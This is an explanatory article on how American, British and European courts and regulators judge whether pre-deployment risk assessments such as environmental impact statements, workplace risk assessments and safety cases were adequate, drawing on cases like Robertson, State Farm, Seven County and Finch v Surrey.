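# How courts and regulators judge whether a pre-deployment risk assessment was adequate

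## What is a pre-deployment risk assessment, and who judges it?

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a written examination, completed before an activity starts, of what harm the activity could cause, how likely and serious that harm is, and what someone will do about it. Laws in many fields require one. A US federal agency must examine the environmental effects of a railway before approving it, an employer must assess the risks of solvents before staff handle them, and the operator of a nuclear plant must make the case for its safety before running it. The writer of the assessment often wants the activity to go ahead, so someone else usually has the power to decide whether the assessment was good enough. An assessment is adequate if it meets the legal standard that applies to it. This is different from being accurate, because a forecast can turn out right or wrong however carefully it was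 made.

### Risk assessments, impact assessments and safety cases

The simplest version of a risk assessment comes from workplace safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out the steps for employers in *Steps needed to manage risk*. Employers look for hazards, decide who might be harmed and how badly, choose further controls, and decide who will put them in place and by when. Those with five or more employees must write down their main findings. Employers must later check that the controls work.

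HSE's *Example COSHH risk assessment* (2025), named after the British rules on hazardous substances, applies this to a shop that mixes paint. The worker at the mixer may breathe in solvent or get it on the skin. The shop already ventilates the room, keeps the paint cool and has a spill kit. It still needs disposable gloves and a lidded bin for used wipes, which should go outside at night. HSE warns that a business that simply puts its own name on the example will not satisfy the law.

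An impact assessment has a wider scope. *General information*, from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), describes it as a way of identifying the future environmental, social, economic or health consequences of an action. Another IAIA briefing defines the "impact" as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. The American form is the environmental impact statement (EIS), which federal agencies must write before major actions that significantly affect the environment.

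In the US Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Justice Kavanaugh (2025) described an unusually long risk assessment. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, was considering an 88-mile line out of Utah's oil-rich Uinta Basin. It published a draft assessment, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and produced over 3,600 pages on wetlands, land use, recreation, air pollution and the movements of big game.

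The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. The argument and evidence can be extensive, and engineers summarise them in a safety case report, as the ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) explains.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketched a safety case for a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The developer has to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to do such harm, and offers test results, expert consultation and reports from outside testers as evidence. Buhl and colleagues meant the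 sketch as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be sound.

A reviewer can find an EIS adequate even if it predicts severe damage, but a safety case that finds unacceptable risk has failed, because its only purpose is to show that the risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues require the developer to make an argument about outcomes in a safety case, not just list the tests it ran and the standards it followed, and they presume a system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

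Legal labels do not follow these distinctions closely. European and British law require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data, but a DPIA consists mostly of risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks", including effects on elections and public debate, which an impact assessor would call social impacts.

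### An assessment made, an adequate assessment, a right decision

In disputes over a project, people tend to conflate whether anyone assessed its risks, whether the assessment was adequate, and whether the decision that followed was right.

There may be a legal dispute over whether anyone had to write an assessment at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), on the law that created the EIS, estimates that 1% or less of the federal actions it covers have led to a full statement. About 4% have led to a shorter environmental assessment, and the remaining 95% or more have fallen into categories that agencies exclude in advance because such actions normally have no significant effect. An agency that wrongly skips its review can expect a court to cancel the decision, a remedy American lawyers call vacatur.

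An assessment can be adequate even if the decision that follows is unwise, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved, in principle, a ski resort at Sandy Butte in Washington State. It expected that development around the resort could worsen air quality and shrink the winter range of a herd of mule deer. An appeals court found the environmental impact statement inadequate, partly because the measures meant to protect the deer did not yet exist. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once the Forest Service had properly identified and evaluated the harm, it could have allowed the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, because the National Environmental Policy Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

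A court may also let an approval stand despite a poor assessment. In a passage of *Seven County* that FindLaw reproduces, Kavanaugh wrote that a flawed environmental impact statement (EIS) does not necessarily require a court to cancel the approval, at least without reason to believe that the agency might refuse the project if it added more to the statement. The judge must guess what the agency would have decided with a fuller statement, and an agency that favoured the project all along will seldom look likely to have refused it. A news report that a court "upheld" an assessment therefore does not necessarily mean that the judges found the project safe or wise, or even that they found the assessment free of faults.

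### Four settings in which someone judges adequacy

The strictest control is a regulator's power to refuse permission. The applicant carries the burden of proof because the activity has not yet begun and won't be permitted without an adequate case. The regulator sees what the applicant submits and can ask for more. Britain's nuclear inspectors usually judge safety by assessing safety cases, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

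The work can be slow and specific. In December 2024 the inspectors raised a point about how the safety case for Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor would deal with internal hazards, such as fire. Fourteen months later they judged the company's response adequate, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-005* (2026). The exchange was part of an early design review, which World Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage* describes as voluntary. An operator still needs a licence for an actual site.

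A court reviewing a public body's decision starts from the opposite presumption, so the challengers must show that the body acted unlawfully. In the United States, they must first show a concrete injury that a court could remedy. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges also generally expect them to have raised their objections during the public comment period, and they usually cannot sue over a draft. There is no jury and usually no new evidence. The Administrative Procedure Act, in the text on govinfo, requires the court to review "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party", which means the papers the agency had before it. The judge typically accepts the agency's findings of fact.

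By the time a court reviews the assessment, the project has been approved, but construction may not have started. The Board approved the Uinta Basin line in December 2021, and construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. Opponents have historically gone to court over fewer than 1% of the more than 100,000 federal actions that fall under NEPA each year.

Many modern laws require the company itself to assess the risks, and often no official approves the assessment in advance. Data protection and platform regulation mostly work this way. A regulator usually examines the assessment only after the service is running, perhaps because of a complaint or a leak. It can demand internal documents and compare what the company predicted with what its product now does.

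The regulator has to prove a breach, but legislation often shifts part of the burden of proof to the organisation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a missing or superficial assessment counts against it. British health and safety law goes further, because employers must do everything "reasonably practicable" to protect people, and an employer prosecuted under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains this test as balancing the level of risk against the money, time or trouble of reducing it.

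After an injury, the question may reach a civil court. The claimant normally has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The judge or jury can see a great deal, because each side must hand over relevant documents, including embarrassing emails and early drafts, and because experts testify. They also know how things turned out, but in a carelessness claim they must set that knowledge aside and ask what the maker should have foreseen. The court decides whether the product was defective or its maker careless. The assessment is only evidence on that question, so the amount of documentation a company has does not determine the outcome.

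One power station or medical device could pass through all four settings in its lifetime. The regulator that decides whether to approve it for deployment has the most power to prevent harm but the least evidence of how it behaves in use. A liability court has far better evidence, but hears the case after the harm has happened.

| Regime | Who writes | Who reviews | Test in a phrase | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
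| US environmental review (EIS) | Federal agency | Federal court | Reasonable and reasonably explained | Return to the agency, with or without vacatur |
| EU data protection (DPIA) | Organisation that controls the data | National data protection authority | Necessity, risks and safeguards examined before high-risk processing | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; order to stop |
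| EU platform regulation (DSA) | Very large platform or search engine | European Commission, with independent auditors | Diligent assessment of systemic risks | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| British nuclear safety case | Operator or applicant | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | No permission to proceed |
| British workplace risk assessment | Employer | HSE, then a criminal court | "Suitable and sufficient" | Order to improve or stop; prosecution |
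| Product liability | Manufacturer | Civil court | Defective product or careless maker | Damages |

### What the reviewer may ask, and how hard

Some of these tests are procedural and govern how someone reaches a decision, including which subjects the assessment covers, whom its writers consult and what they publish. Others are substantive and govern the result. NEPA is entirely procedural. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted it in the ski resort case with the Endangered Species Act, whose central requirement is substantive. Under that Act, each agency must ensure that its action is not likely to jeopardise the continued existence of a protected species. If mule deer had been protected and the resort had been likely to jeopardise their survival, a thorough EIS would not have been enough to save the permit.

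A judge with no training in ecology can apply a procedural standard, and the standard gets information to people who can use it. In the ski resort case, the justices thought such procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", and they noted that an EIS also gives local authorities warning and time to prepare. But an agency can fully meet a procedural standard and change nothing. A substantive standard prevents this, but only if the reviewer can independently determine how large the risk is.

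Another rule, the standard of review, determines how closely a court may re-examine someone else's judgment. American judges decide for themselves what a statute means. When the statute leaves a matter to an agency's discretion, Kavanaugh explained, they ask only whether the agency acted reasonably and explained its decision reasonably. Both kinds of review can apply to the same word. NEPA, for example, requires a "detailed" statement, and the court decides what "detailed" means while the agency decides which details to include.

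According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency can still fail a reasonableness test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. American courts expect agencies to give a problem serious consideration, which they call a "hard look".

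Deference means accepting a reasonable judgment even when the reviewer would have judged differently. The Supreme Court decided the railway case on that basis. The appeals court had faulted the Board for not studying in more depth the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that how far to extend the study was largely the Board's choice, and that courts should not interfere with such choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He also held that NEPA did not require the Board to study those separate projects at all.

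Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for three justices in a separate opinion (also on FindLaw), reached the same result but relied much less on deference. In her view, the Board had no legal power to refuse a railway because of what other people would do with the oil it carried, so it had no duty to study those effects further. Her reasoning excuses an agency that the law bars from acting on the effects in question, while Kavanaugh's also protects an agency that could have looked further and reasonably chose not to.

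He argued for deference partly on grounds of competence, since an EIS is full of scientific and predictive judgments. He also wrote that intrusive review had delayed or blocked many projects and driven agencies that feared lawsuits to write ever longer statements. The Congressional Research Service notes that others consider the worry about delay "overblown". Their view has some support, since only a small share of actions reach a court, but fear of a lawsuit may also lead agencies to lengthen statements that are never challenged.

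Courts defer to an agency largely because the legislature gave the decision to that agency. A company assessing its own product has no such mandate, and no general rule requires a regulator to defer to it. In practice, though, the regulator may depend on the company's tests for most of what it knows about the product.

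## How do American courts judge an environmental impact statement?

American courts ask whether the agency considered the project's significant effects, looked at feasible alternatives and explained its choices reasonably. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not contain this test and gives opponents of a project no general right to sue, so they sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and ask the court to set aside the approval as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set a precedent for NEPA challenges in 1971 when it found that the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing rules fell short of the statute. In *A New Era in Federal Environmental Law*, Damien Schiff and Charles Yates (2025) trace back to that decision a long conflict between some lower courts, which enforced NEPA strictly, and the Supreme Court, which never ruled for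 a challenger.

### What NEPA requires

An environmental impact statement must cover the likely effects of the action, any unavoidable harm, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing), the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would irreversibly commit. The agency must also consult other agencies and take public comments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the page limit is generally 150 to 300 pages and the deadline is two years.

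The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, used to set more detailed rules for the whole government. It withdrew them in 2025 and left each agency to write its own procedures. *NEPA Without CEQ* (Behimer and Courchesne) reports that the Interior Department repealed most of its NEPA regulations and moved most of its procedures into a handbook. Judges therefore have fewer binding rules to hold an agency to, and rely more on the statute and their own precedents.

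The ski resort case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley*, shows how much work a purely procedural duty can require. The Forest Service wrote almost 150 pages and compared five levels of development, from no resort to 16 lifts serving 10,500 skiers. State game officials warned that the mule deer herd could shrink by more than half. The Forest Service put the possible loss at 15% and set out the state's view alongside its own. It also listed ways to limit the damage, such as zoning rules to protect the deer's winter range, but these mostly depended on the county and the state, and nobody had adopted them.

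The appeals court wanted a finished plan for limiting the damage and, because the effect on the deer was so uncertain, a "worst case analysis". The U.S. Supreme Court required neither. An agency must discuss protective measures in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, since a harm is less serious if it can be cured at small expense than if great expense would only reduce it. But requiring a finished plan would have turned a duty to inform into a duty to protect. The White House council had dropped the worst-case rule in 1986 because it thought the rule gave too much weight to highly speculative harms. It instead asked agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. The Court accepted the council's reason for the change.

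### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

The leading account of the test comes from a case about seatbelts. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. The federal road safety agency concluded that the rule might bring little benefit for its cost of about $1 billion and cancelled it, and insurers sued.

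Justice White (1983) wrote in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that includes a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". His opinion is also the source of the four faults that can defeat an agency under a reasonableness test, and this case, which concerned seatbelts, helps show what they mean.

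The law let the road safety agency weigh costs, so the agency had relied only on factors that Congress intended it to consider. But White reminded the agency that Congress had put safety first.

The agency lost mainly because it had entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. It did not have to choose that option, but it had to discuss it, and Justice White found no sentence in its decision that did.

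The agency also came close to contradicting its own evidence when it rejected seat belts that owners could not detach. It feared the public would hate them as much as an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. But these belts did not interfere with driving, and evidence in the record suggested that people would react differently to them.

White did not need to decide whether the cancellation was also too implausible to attribute to the agency's expertise. He added that judges may uphold a poorly written decision if they can follow the agency's reasoning, but may not supply reasons the agency never gave or accept reasons its lawyers thought of later.

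The agency had also argued that "substantial uncertainty" about the benefits justified canceling the rule. White accepted that agencies must often act before the data settle a question, but he did not accept the phrase as an explanation in itself. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. The agency was entitled to doubt that this would hold for everyone, because the buyers in the surveys were unusual and their cars would not start unless they used the belt. But it had overlooked that an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so the inertia that stops people from buckling an ordinary belt would also stop them from detaching an automatic one.

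All nine justices agreed that the agency had given no explanation on airbags. They disagreed about how good an explanation must be, and four dissented on the detachable belts because they thought the agency's explanation there was adequate, if "by no means a model".

### Nuclear waste and the limits of science

Eighteen days before the seatbelt decision, the Court had ruled on an agency that faced far greater uncertainty and handled it better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the waste from each new power station it licensed. To avoid repeating the work each time, the Commission drew up one table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of a typical reactor's fuel. It assumed that no radioactive material would ever escape from long-term storage once the operators had sealed the repository. Licensing boards had to use this "zero-release assumption" and could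 not reopen it.

The Commission was open about its uncertainty. It planned to bury the waste several hundred metres down in a bed of salt, and acknowledged that a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging could let in water, which might dissolve the waste and carry it to the surface. It explained that such events were unlikely and that salt tends to close up after some kinds of damage. It called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable". Its staff had also modelled how contaminated water would flow from a failed repository and found the consequences insignificant, and the table cited their studies.

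The D.C. Circuit still struck the rule down. It reasoned that because the boards had to use a zero, the uncertainty could never count against any power station, however well the Commission had described it.

The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Justice O'Connor (1983) agreed that an agency must take every significant environmental risk into account in its decision. But she held that the Commission could do this once for all power stations, because they would all send their waste to the same kind of place. The Commission had considered the uncertainty and concluded that it was too small to affect the decision on any individual licence. The Court only had to decide whether that conclusion was arbitrary.

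O'Connor gave three reasons why it was not. First, the Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, and was studying in separate programmes how and where to store the waste. Second, the zero was only one figure in a table of otherwise generally cautious estimates. For example, the Commission had assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. Third, the Commission was making predictions within its own expertise "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

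The second reason is the weakest, because even if the Commission overestimated the gas that escapes in the first years, that would not show how much a failed repository would leak centuries later. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, had complained that the agency was using a table of numbers to hide its answer to the real question, which was whether to license reactors at all without a solution for the waste.

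The third reason is stronger. Nobody had ever run such a repository, and the Commission's staff admitted that they could not rigorously verify its long-term risks. A judge had no results to compare with the prediction, but could check whether the Commission had identified the ways the repository might fail, estimated how likely they were and worked out the consequences. The decision is also narrower than it may seem, because the challengers objected to how the Commission used the zero-release figure and had not seriously disputed that zero release was the most likely outcome.

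### The Uinta Basin railway

The Supreme Court returned to this kind of deference in *Seven County*. The Surface Transportation Board expected about four to ten trains a day on the proposed railway, mostly carrying crude oil. Its EIS forecast how many wells the railway might lead to and estimated that the extra oil could produce between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, the higher figure being about Sweden's share.

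The Board stopped there because nobody had yet planned the new wells, and other agencies would decide whether to allow them. It also did not know which refineries would buy the oil, and it could not keep oil off the line because a railway must carry any cargo on reasonable request. One member, Oberman, dissented. He thought the Board could reject a railway because of the drilling it would cause, particularly this one, whose "entire purpose" was to increase oil production.

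The D.C. Circuit largely agreed with him in 2023. It held that the drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable and that the Board could have estimated the pollution around the refineries from the expected train traffic. The court said the Board had the power to consider such harm because it had a duty to consider "public convenience and necessity". The court also found serious errors in the Board's study of the existing track beside the Colorado River and cancelled the approval. The railway's backers took only the question of drilling and refining to the Supreme Court.

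One of Kavanaugh's two grounds for reversing was deference to the agency. Courts must defer to the agency's choices about how far a study extends, which alternatives are feasible, which effects are significant and how much detail to give, as long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The agency must still address the effects of the project itself, which for this railway included damage to wildlife habitat, soil washing into streams and air pollution from the trains.

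Kavanaugh's other ground was that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. NEPA refers to the "proposed action", which he read to mean the project at hand. That project's effects can include distant or delayed ones, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. But if a new highway might lead someone to build houses nearby, the agency that approves the highway does not have to study the effects of the houses, even if it can foresee them.

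He borrowed this limit from the law of negligence, where a person is not liable for every harm that would not have happened without them. The Board also had no authority over wells or refineries, which made the connection even weaker. He recognised that some cases would be hard to classify, such as when a developer builds homes next to a ski resort while the resort is also being built. Even then, a court should accept any reasonable line the agency draws. He added that good practice might call for more study than a court could order.

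All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but Sotomayor and two colleagues would have decided the case in two steps. A court would first ask whether the law governing the agency lets it change or refuse the project because of the effect in question. If not, the agency can leave the effect out. In 2004, for example, the Court excused a road safety agency from studying pollution from Mexican trucks because the President had decided to let them in and the agency could not stop them. If the agency has the power to act but considers the effect too remote, the court would then ask whether that judgment was arbitrary. The railway case ended at the first step, but an agency with wider powers would have more to study.

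### What agencies have won and lost since

The lower courts have mostly followed Kavanaugh. *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction* (Babst, 2025) describes two rulings in which the D.C. Circuit upheld reviews of gas pipelines by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In one, the judges let the Commission study only a facility at the border and leave out separate projects upstream and downstream. In the other, about a pipeline to serve the Tennessee Valley Authority, they declared that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be. The Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the West, has extended the same deference to the shorter environmental assessments.

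Agencies won more than 80% of the cases that the law firm WilmerHale reviewed in *One Year After Seven County* (2026), but they still lose some. A federal court in Washington State rejected a Forest Service review because its maps and plans were too vague for anyone to assess the effects or comment usefully. In a case about a project in Alaska, the Forest Service had built its own growth forecasts into the project's stated purpose. The court held that this purpose was so narrow that it settled the outcome in advance and ruled out reasonable alternatives.

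A Montana case from December 2025 shows why vagueness can matter. The Forest Service had approved logging across 16,500 acres near Yellowstone National Park, along with temporary roads, before deciding exactly where either would go. The agency had counted the miles of road, but grizzly bears need habitat away from roads, so the effect on them depended on where the roads ran. According to the National Law Review's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* (2026), the court held that the agency could not approve the project first and work out such details later.

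The judge also faulted the Forest Service for not analysing worst-case scenarios, even though *Robertson* held that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. The two rulings may be consistent, because in the Montana case the agency had left open the details that would determine how bad the worst case was. The Montana case is an imperfect guide to how courts judge impact statements under NEPA, because it concerned an environmental assessment and the court also relied on forestry and endangered species laws that impose stricter duties.

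The clearest example of ignored evidence is a March 2023 sale in which the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management offered oil and gas leases over some 73 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico. The National Marine Fisheries Service had already reported that the endangered Rice's whale ranged more widely in the Gulf than scientists had believed. The Bureau did not respond to this report in its EIS, although the sale's effect on the whales depended on where they lived. It also estimated greenhouse gas emissions from old data that did not reflect recent energy laws, and did not adequately explain why it could not make a reasonable forecast. The judge found both omissions unlawful but accepted the Bureau's work on oil spills and alternatives.

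The judge made those findings before *Seven County*. He applied that decision only to the remedy when he left the leases in force in *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The finding about the whale would probably survive under *Seven County*, because the Bureau had ignored a specific report about an effect of its own project. The finding about emissions is less likely to survive, because it concerns the choice of data and method, where courts now defer most readily.

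A challenger who argues that an agency should have studied an effect in more depth, used a better model or examined someone else's project will now probably lose. The challenger has a better chance by showing that the agency skipped a significant effect of its own project, ignored important contrary evidence, left open the details on which the harm depends, or defined its purpose so narrowly that only one option could meet it. According to WilmerHale, agencies also remain vulnerable if they fail to consider how a project's effects combine with those of obviously adjacent projects. A judge can often find such gaps by reading the documents, without settling a scientific dispute.

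### Does deference gut the statute?

Critics of *Seven County* argue that, because NEPA requires only that an agency properly examine environmental effects before it acts, the statute will have little effect if courts stop checking the quality of that examination. A lawyer who had litigated many NEPA cases made a similar complaint in *NEPA: Not So Well at Twenty* (1990), arguing that the Supreme Court had spent two decades narrowing the Act or reversing lower courts that had read it broadly.

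Behimer and Courchesne object to how Kavanaugh used the nuclear waste case. O'Connor had said that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, as opposed to simple findings of fact. Kavanaugh applied her words to speculative, predictive and scientific judgments in general, and even to an agency's view of what counts as "significant" or "feasible". Forecasting railway traffic is much more ordinary than predicting how a salt bed will behave over centuries.

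They are right about the quotation, but Kavanaugh had other support. In the seatbelt case, White let the agency decide how far the driver surveys applied to the wider public, which was not a question at the frontiers of science. But he also required the agency to explain its decision, and some courts now seem to ask for less. WilmerHale reports that judges have sometimes inferred where an agency drew the line between projects, and then deferred to it. That is hard to reconcile with White's rule that a court may not supply the agency's reasons. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court should keep a strong version of that duty.

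Kavanaugh defended deference by arguing that close judicial review had delayed projects, made impact statements ever longer, raised costs and kept some projects from starting. He added that opponents had used NEPA even against wind and solar farms, which can benefit the environment. In *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, Driggs, Thomas and Granier, three lawyers who have represented mining interests, cite an Alaskan gold mine that started production 17 years late because of NEPA reviews and lawsuits.

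One mine does not show how common such delays are, and the lawyers had an interest in the argument. The evidence about length is also less clear than the railway's 3,600-page EIS suggests. Sotomayor pointed out that the report itself was 600 pages, and the rest was appendices and replies to public comments. Six hundred pages is still four times the 150-page limit that Congress set in 2023. That limit weakens the case for using deference to keep statements short, since agencies must now keep them short anyway, but opponents can still sue over what an agency left out to meet it.

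## How do British and European courts judge an environmental assessment?

British and European courts use two tests, one much stricter than the other. In an ordinary environmental impact assessment, a planning authority can rely on an imperfect environmental statement, and can approve the project even if the statement predicts serious harm. If a project might damage a protected habitat, the authority must normally refuse permission unless the assessment leaves no reasonable scientific doubt that the project will not harm the site. Both tests come from EU directives, and Britain kept them in its own regulations after leaving the EU.

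In Britain the developer writes the environmental statement, rather than a government agency as in the United States. A public authority, often the local council, judges whether the statement is good enough, and the court then reviews that judgment.

### When an imperfect statement is good enough

The leading English rule comes from a dispute over a landfill in Derbyshire. A waste company wanted to put about 850,000 cubic metres of waste into a pit at a former colliery, and the county council, which owned a fifth of the company, gave permission. A neighbour named Blewett, who had chronic bronchitis, argued that the environmental statement had left the real assessment of the risks to groundwater and health until after the decision.

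In *Blewett v Derbyshire County Council* (2003), Mr Justice Sullivan of the High Court called this kind of argument "unduly legalistic". He held that the council decides whether an environmental statement contains enough information, and that a court may intervene only if the council's decision is irrational. Because a developer's own statement may contain mistakes and omissions, the regulations require the council to publicise it, consult specialist bodies and consider all the comments alongside it. A statement fails only if it is so deficient that nobody could reasonably call it an environmental statement, and Sullivan expected such cases to be "few and far between". Like Kavanaugh, he worried that a stricter rule would lead to defensive statements that obscure the main issues with too much detail.

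The consultation in Derbyshire did fill some gaps. The Environment Agency raised questions about groundwater, and the company supplied a further report. The local health authority compared the rate of birth defects around the site with the North Derbyshire average and found no significant difference. The council barred most hazardous waste, partly to reassure residents.

Blewett won anyway, because the council had not considered whether the site was the best practicable environmental option for the waste, according to Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Blewett) v Derbyshire County Council*. Lawyers still rely on Sullivan's rule. For example, *Appellant Legal Response to Clarke* (2026), a developer's submission to a planning inquiry in Wales, quotes it to argue that adequacy is mainly for the decision maker to judge.

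Consultation cannot fix a gap in an assessment if the public never sees the missing information. *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (Tromans, David and Keating, 2025) describes a Northern Irish case about the A5, a new dual carriageway. Officials had produced new estimates of the greenhouse gases from extra cross-border traffic but had not consulted anyone on them. The court held that this was one of several reasons the approval could not stand.

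Tromans and colleagues, who are planning barristers, argue that adequacy cannot be left entirely to the council's judgment, because the public also needs enough information to respond. This fits Sullivan's reasoning that gaps in the statement could be excused because outsiders could point them out.

### Are emissions from burning oil an effect of the well?

Councils have much less freedom to decide what counts as an effect of a project. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024). A developer wanted to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years, producing perhaps 3.3 million tonnes. The council first advised the developer to assess how much the oil would contribute to global warming. The developer assessed only the emissions from the site, arguing that it did not control what happened to the oil later and that other regulators would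 deal with any pollution. The council accepted this and gave permission in 2019. Sarah Finch, who lived nearby, challenged the decision.

The developer had estimated only the site's own emissions, at 140,958 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and called their effect on the climate "negligible". During the case, a council officer calculated that burning the 3.3 million tonnes of oil would release about 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on 3.22 tonnes for each tonne of oil. That is about 75 times the developer's figure.

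The High Court ruled that these emissions could never count as effects of the wells, because drivers and other consumers would burn a refined product made somewhere else. The Court of Appeal thought a council could reasonably decide either way, depending on whether it saw a "sufficient causal connection". According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2024), all five justices rejected the Court of Appeal's approach because it would let two councils give opposite answers to the same question and both be right.

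Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority of three, treated the question as one of causation. All sides agreed that the oil would inevitably go through refineries and that someone would eventually burn it. Extraction was therefore sufficient to cause the emissions, and it was also necessary, because oil left in the ground does not burn. Leggatt called this the strongest possible form of causal connection. Refining did not break the connection, because it does not change the oil's basic nature or intended use. The location of the burning did not matter either, because carbon dioxide warms the climate wherever it is released. The developer also had control over the emissions, since it could prevent all of them by not extracting the oil.

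In the High Court, Mr Justice Holgate had worried that a steelworks would then have to assess the emissions of every car that contained its steel. Leggatt replied that steel has many uses and that its later effects depend on countless decisions nobody can predict. Developers have to assess only effects that are likely and "capable of meaningful assessment", a phrase the New Law Journal quotes from his judgment.

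Lord Sales, joined in dissent by Lord Richards, thought the directive's reference to effects "of the project" did not naturally include emissions from burning the oil. He argued that national governments set climate policy, and that a county council could do little with the emissions figure except refuse permission because it was too high, which would let a local body override national policy. He also thought collecting the information would impose a disproportionate burden. He would have excluded these emissions as a matter of law rather than let councils decide whether to include them.

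Leggatt answered that the public needs to know what environmental harm a project would cause, even if the council cannot reduce it. If county councils were the wrong bodies to assess such effects, the government could give the task to another body. This answers the concern about councils well, because ministers already decide whether to approve offshore oil fields.

Leggatt's causation argument shows that the project would lead to the burning of this particular oil, but not that total emissions would rise by the same amount, because other producers might sell less if Horse Hill sold more. He addressed this with a UN estimate that each barrel left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long term. If that range applied to Horse Hill, the net increase would be roughly 2 to 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at least 15 times what the developer had assessed.

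European courts have disagreed about whether an oil project's assessment must include emissions from burning the oil. *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions* (Mayer, 2025) compares conflicting national decisions under the same directive, including an earlier Scottish ruling that the assessment for the Vorlich oil field could leave these emissions out. The Oslo District Court had reached the same answer as Leggatt, who cited its decision, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R (Finch on behalf of the Weald Action Group & Others)*. A year after *Finch*, the US Supreme Court gave a contrary answer on indirect effects in *Seven County*.

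### How courts have applied *Finch*

In a 2024 case about a proposed coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria, Holgate applied the decision that had overturned his own. He found it unlawful to rely on an unsupported claim that the mine's coal would replace imports, and held that the developer, not the public, must provide the full information. In early 2025 a Scottish court ruled that the government had unlawfully approved the Jackdaw gas field and the Rosebank oil field in the North Sea. According to Tromans and colleagues, both developers submitted new assessments later that year.

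The British government issued new guidance for offshore projects in June 2025. Developers must start from the presumption that people will burn all the oil and gas, and compare the project with a future in which those emissions do not occur. They may argue that their production would replace imports, but only to put the emissions in context, and they need evidence that nobody else would buy the fuel Britain stopped importing. They also cannot just compare one field's emissions with the global total, which would make almost any project look insignificant.

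*Finch* has also affected farming. A Shropshire farm planned to keep 200,000 chickens, which would produce 3,600 tonnes of manure a year. Under the planning conditions, the farm could send the manure to a plant that would turn it into biogas and a fertiliser called digestate. The council had not considered what would happen when farmers spread the digestate. Mr Justice Fordham rejected the argument that processing the manure broke the causal chain, just as Leggatt had rejected the argument about refining. Digestate is a harder case than oil because its effects depend on where farmers spread it, but the council had not assessed it at all.

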